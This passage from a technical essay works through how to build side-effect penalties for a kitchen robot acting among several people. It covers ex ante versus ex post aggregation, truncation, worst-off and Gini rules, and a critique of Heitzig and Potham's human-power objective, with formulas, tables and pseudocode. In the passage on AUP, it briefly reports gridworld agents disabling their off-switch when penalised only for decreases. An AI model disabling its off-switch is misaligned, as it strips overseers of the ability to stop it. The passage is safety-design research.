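| B | 5 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 10 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

With equal coefficients, the robot chooses A. If the designer triples Ben's coefficient to protect him, his 3 under C becomes 9, which makes him look better off than he is, and the robot chooses C, the action that harms him most. A coefficient of zero is even worse. It should make the robot ignore Ben, but his weighted value would then be 0 after every action. That would always be the minimum, so the robot would ignore Ana too.

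With negative values the formula works as intended, since multiplying a negative value by 3 makes it lower. In many gridworlds the agent loses a point at each step, so a designer who tests the formula there may not notice the problem. The designer can avoid the problem by multiplying losses instead of values and choosing the action whose largest weighted loss, αᵢLᵢ, is smallest. With a coefficient of 3 for Ben, the largest weighted losses are 12 for A, 5 for B and 21 for C, so the robot chooses B, which is best for Ben.

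The person with the largest loss need not be the worst off. Suppose Ana starts at 60 and Ben at 10. Ben ends up at 6 under A, 9 under B and 3 under C, while Ana never falls below 55. A rule based on levels, such as Rawls's maximin, selects B, while the rule based on losses still selects A. Harsanyi points out that maximin requires comparing different people's levels, while a sum requires comparing only differences, such as gains and losses. A penalty that records only losses therefore can't apply Rawls's rule. Switching to levels wouldn't make comparisons between people any easier, because Harsanyi shows that if people's utilities are cardinal, as they must be for an expected value to make sense, anyone who can compare levels across people can also compare differences.

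The worst-off rule is also extreme, because it would choose A even if Ana lost only a hundredth of a point more under B than under A, while Ben still lost 3 points less. The separateness of persons is a reason to give the larger loss extra weight, but hardly unlimited weight. The generalised Gini rule that Alamdari and colleagues mention lets the designer set how much extra weight it gets. If Ana and Ben start at the same level and the larger loss counts double, the totals are 12 for A, 11 for B and 14 for C, so B remains best. If the larger loss counts triple, A and B tie, and at any higher weight the robot chooses A.

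## Choosing the order of expectation, truncation and comparison between people

A designer who has chosen expected loss within each person and the worst-off rule between people still can't write down the penalty, because the two steps can come in either order. The robot can work out each person's expected loss and then look for the largest. This is the ex ante order, which led to action A in the kitchen. If L*ᵢ* now stands for what person *i* loses in one possible case, the formula is

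$$\max_i\ \mathbb{E}[L_i]$$

In the ex post order, the robot finds the largest loss in each possible case and then takes the expectation over the cases:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i L_i\big]$$

Under action A, the largest loss is Ana's (8) if she wants coffee and Ben's (4) if she wants tea. These two losses average 6.

| Action | Largest loss if Ana wants coffee | Largest loss if she wants tea | Ex post | Ex ante |
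|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The robot now chooses B. Only A's figure changes, because A is the only action for which Ana's taste determines who is worst off. The ex post figure is never lower than the ex ante one, because the largest loss in each case is at least as large as any particular person's loss. Under the sum rule the order makes no difference, because the expected total equals the total of the expected losses. Anyone who gives extra weight to larger losses has to choose an order, and Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015) write that economists have often hesitated between the two approaches.

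### When people lose together

The ex post order requires information about how people's losses are correlated, which the ex ante order doesn't. Suppose two people each have a 50% chance of losing 10, so each has an expected loss of 5. If exactly one of them must lose, the largest loss is always 10. If they lose together or not at all, the expected largest loss is 5, and if their chances are independent, it is 7.5. The ex ante figure, the largest expected loss, is 5 in all three cases.

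So the robot needs the joint distribution of people's goals, which gives a probability to every combination. The kitchen example avoids this problem because Ben's losses are certain. The indexed reward of Alamdari and colleagues doesn't include the joint distribution, since P(V*ᵢⱼ*) covers one person at a time. With ten people who each have two possible goals, there are 20 such probabilities but 1,024 combinations. A robot could sample combinations instead of listing them all, but it would still need information about which goals tend to occur together. For example, if two housemates both want coffee on cold mornings, their goals are not independent, and a survey of strangers won't show this.

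Some people will doubt that losing together is better. The proof of Harsanyi's theorem relied on treating a shared toss and a split toss as equally good, since each person's own chances are the same in both. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2010) argues that the two differ in what the evaluator knows. When exactly one of two people must lose, the evaluator knows everything about the final distribution except who loses, which shouldn't matter to an impartial judge. When both get the same outcome, the evaluator doesn't know the final distribution, and the pair is in much the same position as one person taking a risk.

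Another worry is that a loss for everyone at once is a catastrophe, which we should do almost anything to avoid. Fleurbaey suspects that this intuition comes from fear for later generations, whom his model already includes among the people affected. A similar answer applies to the kitchen example. If Ana could normally borrow coffee from Ben, losing both supplies is worse for each of them than losing one, and the loss figures should include this extra harm before we combine them.

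### Diamond's coin

The best-known argument for the ex ante order is an objection to Harsanyi in Diamond (1967), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. A government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens. It can give the good to the first citizen or toss a coin to decide who gets it. As in Parfit's case of Jack and Jill, expected utility theory ranks the two policies equally if both citizens count equally, but many people prefer the coin toss because it gives both citizens a chance.

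Suppose the robot can't avoid causing a loss of 4 to either Ana or Ben. If it always picks Ben, the largest expected loss is 4. If it tosses a coin, each has an expected loss of 2, so the toss is better under the ex ante worst-off rule. The largest loss ex post is 4 either way.

Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, support Diamond with a real case. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped to force some passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial said that the victims should have been chosen by lot. One reason he gave was that a lottery puts people with equal rights on an equal footing. Another was that it guards against partiality. This second reason applies whatever the order of the steps. A robot that always harms Ben when the figures are tied may have learned a bias that nobody has noticed, and tossing a coin would remove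 that bias.

Defenders of the ex post order can also give weight to fair chances. Fleurbaey argues that if the coin matters, losing after a fair toss is a better outcome for Ben than losing without one, and the utility figures should already include the difference. With suitably adjusted figures, the ex post rule would favour the coin too. For a penalty, the value function then has to depend on whether Ben had a chance as well as on the condition of the kitchen, so the state must contain a record of the toss.

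### A robot that can draw again

If the robot is allowed to randomise, the ex ante worst-off rule no longer favours A. Suppose it chooses between B and C by drawing one of eleven cards, seven marked B and four marked C. Ana's expected loss is then 5 × 7/11 and Ben's is (7 × 1 + 4 × 7)/11. Both are about 3.2, less than the 4 they would each lose under A.

If the robot looks at its card and sees that it is marked B, Ana now faces a loss of 5, while a new draw would again reduce the largest expected loss to 3.2. The robot therefore puts the card back. It would do the same with a card marked C, so it keeps drawing and never does its job.

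Epstein and Segal discuss the same regress in Diamond's example, where a government that prefers to toss a coin seems to have an equally good reason to toss it again. They blame the assumption that the decision-maker chooses after the toss as if it had never happened. In their version, the decision-maker ranks each remaining option by the whole plan it belongs to, including the branch that didn't happen. If the robot planned to redraw whenever it got B, its overall chance of C would rise to about 60%, and Ben's expected loss would rise to 4.6. If it planned to redraw after C, Ana's expected loss would rise to 4.3. Both losses are higher than 3.2, so the robot keeps its card.

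Re-evaluating can also lead the agent to change other parts of the plan. In another of Epstein and Segal's examples, society allocates one indivisible unit of health and two units of money between two people. The health is worth 10 to whoever gets it. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person, and two units are worth 3. Society maximises the product of the two people's expected utilities, which is the Nash product measured from zero. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that each expects 7. But if society applies the product again after the toss, it gives all the money to the loser, because 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. If both people had known this beforehand, each would have expected only 6.5. Epstein and Segal solve this by updating the weights after the toss so that the original plan stays best.

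An agent that follows this advice has to remember the options it lost by chance and know when to start counting. Harsanyi objected to Diamond that genes and circumstances are already distributed by a natural lottery, and asked why an official lottery should be any fairer. Epstein and Segal reply that another toss helps only if the options are still equally good for society after taking earlier tosses into account, but their model doesn't specify when to start counting. If the robot starts over every evening, Ben can lose ten fair draws in a row without his losses affecting the next one. If it starts on the day it was installed, it needs a record of every draw since then.

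The ex post order avoids the regress. A lottery's ex post figure is the average of the figures for its possible actions, so it can't be better than the best of them. The eleven cards give about 5.7, while B gives 5 for certain, so the robot has no reason to draw a card and nothing to reconsider.

### Deciding early or late

*Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (Myerson, 1981) connects the choice of rule to the time of the decision. Its theorems concern functions that select one allocation of utilities from each set of feasible allocations.

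Suppose a robot's job will spill something onto either Ana's shelf or Ben's, with equal probability. The robot can leave the mess where it falls, so that the shelf's owner loses 4 and the other person loses nothing, or spread it over both shelves, so that each loses 3. If the robot decides after the spill, it spreads the mess under the worst-off rule, because the largest loss is then 3 instead of 4. If it applies the same rule to expected losses and commits to a choice before the spill, it leaves the mess in place, because each person's expected loss is then 2 instead of 3. Under the sum rule, it leaves the mess in place whenever it decides, because the total loss is 4 instead of 6.

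A linear choice function gives the same expected result whether a group decides before or after it learns which situation it is in. Myerson proves that a linear function that is also Pareto optimal (it never selects an allocation that could be improved for everyone) must be utilitarian. Concavity is a weaker condition than linearity, and allows timing to matter as long as nobody expects to lose by deciding early. A function that is concave, Pareto optimal and independent of irrelevant alternatives (removing options it didn't select doesn't change its choice) must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. The Nash product is Pareto optimal and independent of irrelevant alternatives but is neither utilitarian nor egalitarian, so there must be cases in which somebody expects to do better if the group waits. *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) completes the first theorem for two people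 by showing that the linear functions are exactly the utilitarian ones that break ties in an egalitarian way.

So a designer who wants timing not to matter should use the sum. A designer who prefers the worst-off rule has to decide when to apply it. In the spill example, applying it early looks attractive because Ana and Ben both expect to lose less.

### What the robot would do if it knew

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) reject that reasoning in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*. In their example, two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, picks one of two medicines and gives it to both. The first medicine leaves each child with a considerable visual impairment (utility 0.8). The second leaves one child with perfect sight (utility 1) and the other with a severe impairment (utility 0.65), but nobody can tell which child will get which result. Each child's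 expected utility is higher with the second medicine, at 0.825.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that if Teresa knew which child would end up at 0.65, she would rightly choose the first medicine for that child's sake. She doesn't know, but she can work out that she would make this choice whichever child it was, so they infer that she should choose the first medicine now. They rely on the principle that if you know you would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible case, you should rank them that way before you know which case is real.

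Teresa could try to justify the gamble by saying that a guardian concerned only with Bill would have accepted it. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that such a guardian would accept it only out of ignorance. A better-informed guardian would be a better representative, and if both guardians were fully informed, one would object. If Teresa could easily have found out who would lose, she couldn't excuse herself by pointing out that the guardians didn't know either.

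The spill case has the same structure. Whichever shelf the spill lands on, a robot using the worst-off rule would want to spread the mess once it had landed, so by this principle the robot should plan to spread it. The ex post order also favours spreading, since the expected largest loss is 3 if the robot spreads the mess and 4 if it leaves it. This order also gives the right answer in Parfit's case of Tom and Ted, where comparing expected levels favoured whichever man was already well off.

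However, the principle only rules out C, which is worse than B whether Ana wants coffee or tea. It doesn't settle the choice between A and B, because a robot would choose B if it knew she wanted coffee and A if it knew she wanted tea. To choose B over A without knowing which she wants, the robot has to average the largest losses, and that requires a further argument.

The principle also does not settle cases involving only one person. If Adam is the only patient, knowing his future would sometimes favour the risky medicine and sometimes the safe one. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve therefore see no objection to using expected value for him, or for several people whose results always coincide. A designer can accept their argument about comparisons between people and still use expected loss for Ana's coffee and tea.

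One of several replies to Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve is that equal chances make an unequal result less unfair, beyond showing that the choice was impartial. They leave open whether this is right, but show how to include it. Teresa should then ask whether two considerable impairments are better than one severe impairment in a child who had a fair chance of perfect sight. Either answer applies in both cases, so she can still decide as she would with full information.

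Another reply concerns the decision-maker's role. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that someone hired by both people to pursue their expected interests may have good reason to take the gamble. In 2009, the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49, because it judged that the expected harms slightly outweighed the benefits for each woman. A doctor acting for one patient could give the same advice. But Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think public officials should also give weight to the women who would end up worst off, those whose cancers went undetected. If Ana and Ben had bought the robot together and told it to minimise their expected losses, it would be in the doctor's position. But they are bystanders who gave it no such instruction, so Teresa is the closer comparison. The comparison isn't perfect, because Teresa confers benefits with a resource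 she rightfully controls, while the robot causes losses in someone else's kitchen.

It's also unclear what a person's expected loss is. *Frege’s Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the ex ante principle isn't completely defined, and explores two ways to complete the definition. Frege's puzzle is about one person or thing with two names. Before the spill, Ana and Ben each expect to lose 2 if the robot leaves the mess. But the owner of the shelf that will get dirty is certain to lose 4, and that person is either Ana or Ben. The expected loss therefore depends on whether the designer records people by name or by a description such as "the owner of the dirty shelf".

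### An ex post rule that leaves shared risks alone

Averaging over cases can introduce a different mistake. Suppose one action makes Ana and Ben each lose 5 for certain, while another gives an equal chance that both lose 8 or both lose nothing. The second action has an expected loss of only 4 for each of them. But if the penalty squares each loss before adding and averaging, it is 50 for the first action and 64 for the second. The robot would choose the first action, which has the higher expected loss for both people, even though they always lose the same amount and there is no inequality to prevent.

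Fleurbaey's criterion corrects this with the equally distributed equivalent. This is the loss which, if everyone bore it, would be exactly as bad as the actual distribution. The robot calculates it in each case and then takes the expectation. With squares, the formula is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sqrt{\tfrac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i^{2}}\,\right]$$

Taking the square root converts the figure back into ordinary units of loss before averaging. The certain action now scores 5 and the shared risk 4, so the robot takes the risk, as Ana and Ben would want. In the kitchen, the scores are about 4.6 for A, 3.6 for B and 4.9 for C. The worst-off rule needs no correction, because the largest loss is already the equally distributed equivalent under that rule.

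Fleurbaey derives this form from three conditions. An option that is better than another in every possible case must be ranked higher overall. When there is no risk, an option that is better for everyone is better overall. When everyone is equal in every case, the ranking must follow their shared expected utility. Rules that compare expected levels violate the first condition. Suppose a change in the climate will make either the tropics or the far north and south much worse off and the other regions better off, with a terrible distribution in both cases. If nobody's expected utility falls, the change counts as harmless under such a rule, even though either result would count as a disaster under the same rule.

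The drawback of Fleurbaey's criterion is that people whom a decision doesn't affect can influence it. Suppose the robot can either make Ana lose 4 for certain or toss a coin to decide whether she loses 8 or nothing. Her expected loss is 4 either way. If Ben loses 4 whatever the robot does, the expected largest loss is 4 without the coin and 6 with it. If Ben's fixed loss is 0 or 9, the two options are tied. So Ben's fixed loss determines whether Ana's gamble is acceptable. Fleurbaey notes that in real life the only people who face no risk are the dead, and it would be odd if their past welfare affected our choices about the future.

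It's tempting to require that the robot ignore Ben when only Ana takes a risk, but that conflicts with the first condition. Take three options, with equal chances of heads and tails:

| Option | Ana: heads, tails | Ben: heads, tails |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Ana's gamble | 1, 8 | 5, 5 |
| Shared gamble | 4, 7 | 4, 7 |

Ana's gamble lowers her expected loss to 4.5 and doesn't affect Ben, so it should be better than the certain option. The certain option should be better than the shared gamble, under which each person's expected loss is 5.5. Ana's gamble should therefore be better than the shared gamble. But the largest loss is smaller under the shared gamble than under Ana's, at 4 against 5 on heads and 7 against 8 on tails, so the worst-off rule ranks the shared gamble higher however the coin lands.

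Fleurbaey proves the general result that a weighted sum is the only option for anyone who accepts the first condition and always approves of a risk that some people share equally, that is good for each of them in expectation, and that doesn't affect anyone else. This is a better argument for the sum than Harsanyi's because it doesn't require treating the split toss and the shared toss as equally good. A designer who gives extra weight to larger losses has to accept that the list of people matters, and should decide who belongs on it before looking at the options.

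### What the learning algorithm has to track

Multi-objective reinforcement learning has studied the same two orders under other names. In this field the agent gets several rewards at each step, one for each objective, and here each person can be an objective. The agent's total return is then a list (G₁, …, Gₙ), and a scalarisation function *f* turns the list into one number. For the worst-off rule, the returns are losses with a minus sign and *f* takes the minimum. There are two criteria for a policy π:

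$$\text{scalarised expected returns:}\quad f\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[G_1],\dots,\mathbb{E}_\pi[G_n]\big)$$

$$\text{expected scalarised returns:}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[f(G_1,\dots,G_n)\big]$$

The first order is ex ante and the second is ex post. If *f* is a weighted sum, they agree and the agent can use ordinary reinforcement learning with a single combined reward. Otherwise, that method is not enough for either criterion.

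For scalarised expected returns, the algorithm has to estimate each person's expected return separately and compare them from the start of the task. If it chose whichever action looked fairest from the current state, it would become the robot that keeps drawing cards, so it has to evaluate whole policies, including randomised ones. One way to do this for the worst-off rule is to give each person a weight, learn the best policy for the weighted sum, raise the weight of whoever has the largest expected loss, and repeat. In the kitchen, the weights settle near 6/11 for Ana and 5/11 for Ben, where B and C are equally good. The solution is the mixture of all the policies learned during this process. Keeping only the last policy gives plain B or plain C, with a largest expected loss of 5 or 7 instead of 3.2.

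Expected scalarised returns are difficult to optimise because *f* applies to the totals for a complete run. Whether another loss for Ana matters depends on how much she and Ben have already lost, so the agent's state has to include a running total for each person, or for each of that person's possible goals if they are uncertain. With these totals in the state, the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with one reward at the end, and a deterministic policy is enough. Alternatively, the agent can score whole runs with *f* and adjust the policy directly. In either case, training has to sample Ana's and Ben's goals from their joint distribution and apply *f* before averaging. An algorithm that learns only one average per person discards information needed to calculate the expected value of *f*.

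A penalty can also mix the two orders. The worst-off formula in the preprint by Alamdari and colleagues averages over goals before it compares agents, so it is ex ante about goals. But the acting agent receives this reward only in the final state, and learning averages the reward over the final states the agent might reach. The formula is therefore ex post about everything that happens during the task, including the agent's own coin tosses. A robot trained with this formula would choose A and wouldn't use the cards. Each value function also averages over what happens after the robot finishes, so the formula is ex ante about those later events. When designers write "expected loss", they need to specify which sources of chance they average over before comparing people.

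### Where to truncate

Truncation replaces a loss L with max(L, 0), so only falls in value count. The point at which the designer applies it also matters, even if the designer adds up losses at both levels.

Suppose an action makes Ana lose 4 if she wants coffee and gain 4 if she wants tea, and the two are equally likely. Truncating the loss under each goal first removes the gain and leaves an expected loss of 0.5 × 4 = 2. Taking the expectation first gives 0. Now suppose that Ana certainly loses 4 and Ben certainly gains 4. If the robot truncates each person's loss before adding, the penalty is 4. If it adds first, Ben's gain cancels Ana's loss and the penalty is 0.

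| What the robot truncates | Ana loses 4 or gains 4 | Ana loses 4, Ben gains 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Each value function | 2 | 4 |
| Each person's expected loss | 0 | 4 |
| The total | 0 | 0 |

A flat penalty with the right weights can produce the first and last rows. It can't produce the middle row, where a person's gain can offset their own loss but not someone else's, because that requires the robot to track which entries belong to Ana. Two sums are therefore equivalent to a single flat sum unless truncation comes between them, so a designer who truncates each person's total has to distinguish the two levels even without using a worst-off rule.

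The argument from the separateness of persons supports truncating before adding across people. Otherwise the robot could take 4 from Ana whenever this gave Ben 4, and report no side effects. Within one person, the answer depends on the order the designer has already chosen. In the ex ante order, Ana's possible gain is part of her expected loss and should count. In the ex post order, the robot looks at one case at a time, and when Ana wants coffee she has lost 4. Truncating in each case gives a result of 2. This is the more cautious choice, and it makes sense if her taste is already fixed and she hasn't agreed to the gamble. If Ana would lose 1 for certain under another action, the robot prefers that action when it truncates her loss under each goal, and prefers the gamble when it truncates her expected loss.

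Alamdari and colleagues include a truncated form of their flat reward, which uses the starting state as its baseline and replaces each V(*s′*) with the smaller of V(*s′*) and V(*s*₀):

$$\sum_V P(V)\,\min\big(V(s'),V(s_0)\big)$$

Alamdari and colleagues explain truncation as a way to penalise a fall in the expected future return without rewarding a rise. Ana's gamble doesn't lower the expected return, but the formula still subtracts 2 because it truncates before averaging. If the value functions belong to different agents, this order gives each of them the protection they need. If they are guesses about one agent, the formula is more cautious than the explanation implies. Alamdari and colleagues also warn that the agent may still cause harm and do just enough good to balance it. Truncation can't prevent this within a single value function. For example, a robot that breaks Ana's cup and leaves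 her an equally useful one causes no loss by this measure.

AUP uses absolute changes instead of truncating. With a weight of 0.5 on each of Ana's goals, her gamble would score 4, and the case in which Ana loses 4 and Ben gains 4 would score 8. (AUP itself has no probabilities, so it would give 8 in both cases before scaling.) Absolute values also have to be taken before averaging, because otherwise gains and losses could cancel to give a penalty of 0. This order is right for AUP's purpose, because an agent that gains power over one thing and loses it over another has still changed what it can do. In gridworld tests with an off-switch, agents penalized only for decreases disabled the switch, while agents penalized for all changes left it alone.

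The same formula is a poor measure of harm to bystanders because it counts helping Ben as hurting him. Suppose one action leaves Ana 1 worse off and Ben 6 better off, and a second leaves each of them 3 worse off. The absolute changes add up to 7 and 6, so the robot chooses the second action, which hurts both people. If each person's change is truncated so that only losses count, the totals are 1 and 6, and the robot chooses the first action.

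## Building a penalty with a separate rule at each level

The choices discussed so far fit into a recipe with six steps:

1. Group the value functions by the person who would bear the loss. In the kitchen, Ana gets two entries and Ben gets one.
2. Give each possible goal a probability, so that every person's probabilities add up to 1. If a visitor may not come at all, the remaining probability goes to a loss of zero.
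3. Give each person a weight αᵢ, and apply it to losses, not to values.
4. Choose a within-person rule and a between-person rule.
5. Decide whether to take expectations before comparing people (ex ante) or afterwards (ex post).
6. Truncate each person's loss before combining people, so that a gain for Ben can't hide a loss for Ana.

Suppose the designer chooses expected loss within each person and the ex ante order. If *b* is the baseline state and *s′* is the state the robot leaves behind, the penalty is

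$$\text{Penalty}(s')=\lambda\left[\sum_i\Big(\alpha_i\max\Big\{0,\ \sum_j P(V_{ij})\big[V_{ij}(b)-V_{ij}(s')\big]\Big\}\Big)^{q}\right]^{1/q}$$

The inner sum is person *i*'s expected loss. The exponent *q* is at least 1 and sets how much extra weight the larger losses get. At *q* = 1 the formula is the sum rule, and as *q* grows it approaches the worst-off rule. With λ and both weights at 1, the kitchen gives these penalties:

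| Action | *q* = 1 | *q* = 2 | *q* = 4 | Very large *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5.7 | 4.8 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The robot chooses B for values of *q* up to just above 3, and A for higher values. A designer who finds both the sum rule and the worst-off rule too extreme can set *q* by judging a few trade-offs like the one between A and B.

The pseudocode covers both orders:

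```
function PENALTY(result):
    if order is "ex ante":
        for each person i:
            expected = 0
            for each possible goal j of person i:
                expected += prob[i][j] * (V[i][j](baseline) - V[i][j](result))
            loss[i] = weight[i] * max(0, expected)
        return lambda * COMBINE(loss)

    if order is "ex post":
        total = 0
        repeat N times:
            draw one goal for every person from the joint distribution
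            for each person i, with drawn goal j:
                loss[i] = weight[i] * max(0, V[i][j](baseline) - V[i][j](result))
            total += COMBINE(loss)
        return lambda * total / N

function COMBINE(loss):
    return (sum over i of loss[i]^q)^(1/q)
```

As in Fleurbaey's criterion, the outer root keeps the result in ordinary units of loss. A cap separate from the penalty limits how much loss the robot may risk without asking. If the cap is 6, the robot has to ask Ana before doing A, because she may lose 8, and ask Ben before doing C.

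Data can supply only some of the inputs:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Who bears each loss | A list of residents or bookings |
| Possible goals and their probabilities | Surveys, repeated questions to one person, or that person's own answer |
| Value functions | Observation or simulation of each person, with that person's abilities |
| Joint distribution of goals (ex post only) | Observation of the same people together |
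| Common scale, weights, *q*, order, truncation, baseline | The designer's judgement |
| λ | The designer's judgement, or automatic adjustment to the harm observed |

### Rewarding power instead of penalising losses

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the independent researcher Ram Potham have published the design that comes closest to this structure. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they proposed an objective for an AI system that acts among several people. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they reworked it and derived most of its formulas from axioms.

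Their robot has no task of its own. It gets a reward for human power, meaning people's capability to attain a wide range of goals, and it doesn't try to work out what anyone actually wants. A penalty gives an agent a reason not to lock a door, and this objective also gives it a reason to open one. The formula has no baseline and doesn't truncate, so gains count as well as losses.

The calculation starts with C, one person's capability to attain one goal. A goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which Ana has coffee. C equals 1 in any of those states. In other states, it is the expected capability one step later, multiplied by a discount factor. C is therefore roughly the probability that the person will attain the goal, reduced for delay. The robot calculates it from a model of how the person behaves when pursuing that goal, including their mistakes. An allergic cook's capability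 would therefore fall if the robot left the kitchen contaminated, even if the robot could still cook there. Since C lies between 0 and 1, nobody can dominate the result by having a larger utility scale.

The within-person rule combines the capabilities of person *h* over all possible goals *g* into individual power:

$$I_h=\log_2\sum_g \big(C_h^{g}\big)^{\zeta},\qquad \zeta>1$$

The sum is an effective number of goals, and the logarithm turns it into bits. If Ana can have either of two drinks for certain, her power is 1 bit, and with four drinks it is 2 bits. The between-person rule combines everyone's individual power into aggregate power:

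$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},\qquad \xi>0$$

The 2025 paper sets ξ to 1. Each person's term in the sum is then 1 divided by their effective number of goals, and a larger sum means less aggregate power. People with few options have the largest terms, so the robot gains most by helping them.

### Opposite axioms for goals and people

The two rules come from opposing axioms. Within a person, shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must count as a gain. Between people, the rule must satisfy the Pigou–Dalton principle, a standard requirement in welfare economics, under which shifting power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one counts as a gain. Heitzig and Potham call the first axiom the dual of this principle.

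Suppose ζ is 2 and Ana has two possible goals. If she is certain to attain one and can't attain the other, her capabilities are (1, 0) and her power is log₂(1 + 0) = 0 bits. If she has an even chance of attaining either, her capabilities are (0.5, 0.5) and her power is lower, at log₂(0.25 + 0.25) = −1 bit. Now suppose ξ is 1 and there are two people. If each has 1 bit of power, P is −log₂(0.5 + 0.5) = 0. If one has 2 bits and the other has none, P is lower, at −log₂(0.25 + 1), or about −0.32. No single rule for one unlabelled list of numbers can reward both unevenness across goals and evenness across people.

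The reason for the first axiom is that a choice between two certain outcomes should count as more power than a choice between two coin tosses. With ζ = 2, the certain outcomes give 1 bit. Two tosses with four different results give four capabilities of 0.5, and their squares add up to 1, which gives 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham also argue for ζ = 2 by symmetry. Someone who fully controls which of *k* outcomes occurs has log₂ *k* bits, and setting ζ to 2 gives the exact negative, −log₂ *k* bits, to someone who faces the same *k* outcomes with equal probability whatever they do.

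They prove that the axioms almost determine the formulas. For individual power, the other requirements include that relabelling goals changes nothing, that adding an unreachable goal changes nothing, and that discounting every capability equally preserves the ranking. Together with the dual axiom, these give a sum of ζ-th powers, with ζ above 1. The logarithm follows if a person's power must add up over two independent situations. For aggregate power, similar requirements give the formula for P, along with the condition that adding a person with unlimited power changes nothing. The axioms don't fix the values of ζ and ξ, so the designer still chooses how strongly to favour certainty within a person and equality between people.

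Equality here means equal power rather than equal resources. Suppose a person who holds a share *m* of a resource has *m*² bits of power. Splitting the resource equally between two people gives each a quarter of a bit, and P is −0.75. Giving it all to one person leaves the other with 0 bits, but P is higher, at about −0.58. In the 2025 paper's version of this example, the robot gives everything to one person, but it splits the resource evenly if power rises in proportion to a person's share or more slowly.

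### The last bit of choice

A corollary in the 2026 paper covers a person whose power falls from 1 bit to 0, which means going from two certain options to one. If *k* other people start at 1 bit each and *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1, no increase in their power can make up for that loss.

With ξ at 1, the rule protects Ana against gains for one other person. She and Ben each contribute 1/2 to the sum at first. If she loses an option, her contribution rises to 1. Ben's stays above zero however many options he gets, so the sum always rises and P always falls. But the protection can fail when two other people gain options. The sum for three people with two options each is 1.5. If Ana drops to one option while the other two get five each, the sum is 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, and the robot counts this as an improvement. With ξ at 2 the guarantee covers gains for three others, and with ξ at 10 it covers 1,023.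 To protect Ana's last bit against gains for any number of people, a designer would have to raise ξ without limit, which would bring the rule closer and closer to the worst-off rule.

People with many options get much less protection. If the robot takes one of Ana's 20 options, it can make up for this by giving Ben two more if he also has 20, or five more if he has 40. Heitzig and Potham concede that their aversion to inequality may look extreme, and defend it with the idea of minimal individual rights. This defence is reasonable if the last option is worth having. But the formula counts goals without weighting them by importance, so it gives a choice between two teaspoons the same protection as a choice between two doctors.

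### How the list of goals affects the choice

To apply the objective to the kitchen, suppose every value function equals 10 before the robot acts, and a person's capability for each goal is a tenth of the value that remains afterward. Action A then leaves Ana with 0.2 for coffee and 1 for tea, and Ben with 0.6. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, Ana's effective number of goals is 0.04 + 1 = 1.04 and Ben's is 0.36. The sum is 1/1.04 + 1/0.36, or about 3.74, and P is about −1.90. The first row of this table gives the figures for all three actions, and the other rows differ only in the list of goals.

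| Goals on the list | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two for Ana, one for Ben | −1.90 | −1.69 | −3.54 | B |
| Two for each, with Ben's second goal unaffected | −0.76 | −1.35 | −0.50 | C |
| As in the first row, weighted by probability | −2.23 | −2.39 | −3.60 | A |

In the first row, Ben appears to have no power before the robot acts (0 bits, against 1 bit for Ana), only because the designer listed one goal for him and two for her. In the second row, the designer has noticed that Ben might also want to sit and read, which the robot doesn't affect. Adding this goal makes Ben look more powerful, so his losses count for less, and the robot chooses the action that harms him most.

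The list of goals can also change which option is better for one person. If the designer divides coffee into four kinds, Ana's effective number of goals becomes 1.16 under A and 1.25 under B, so B is now better for her. Heitzig and Potham recognise that some goals come in many more variations than others, and warn that this invites mistakes and manipulation. Their alternative is to make every state of the world model a possible goal. The designer then no longer chooses the goals, but still chooses how finely the model describes the world, and a model that distinguishes four kinds of coffee will again produce four coffee goals. They list the model's level of detail among the things that could lead to convenient but inaccurate results.

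The preference for attainable goals can also work against rare ones. Suppose Ana has a capability of 0.8 for making breakfast and 0.3 for getting hold of a rare medicine. If the robot raises the first to 1 and lowers the second to 0.1, her power rises from about −0.45 bits to just above zero, even though the sum of the two capabilities stays at 1.1. The formula doesn't account for the medicine mattering more.

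The third row of the table uses a variant suggested by Heitzig and Potham, which replaces the sum over goals with an expected value, based on probabilities that the robot updates as it learns about a person. Each person's probabilities add up to 1, so having a longer list of goals is no longer an advantage. In the kitchen example, this variant leads to A. A robot that learns slowly would mostly preserve options, while one that learns quickly would act more like an ordinary assistant.

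However, the exponent ζ makes this variant less cautious than expected loss. If the probability that Ana wants coffee is 0.7, expected loss favours B for her. With ζ at 2, A scores 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 1, or about 0.33, while B scores 0.25. A stays ahead until the probability of coffee reaches about 0.78. The reliability axiom makes sense if the list measures what Ana can do. If the list represents uncertainty about a single wish, the axiom rewards the robot for securing one goal completely, even though it may be the wrong one. A designer who uses beliefs would do better to restore expected value by setting ζ to 1, although the axiom rules out that setting.

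### From reward to constraint

So far P describes a single moment. Long-term power L extends it over time and uncertainty:

$$L(s_t)=-\log_2\,\mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}$$

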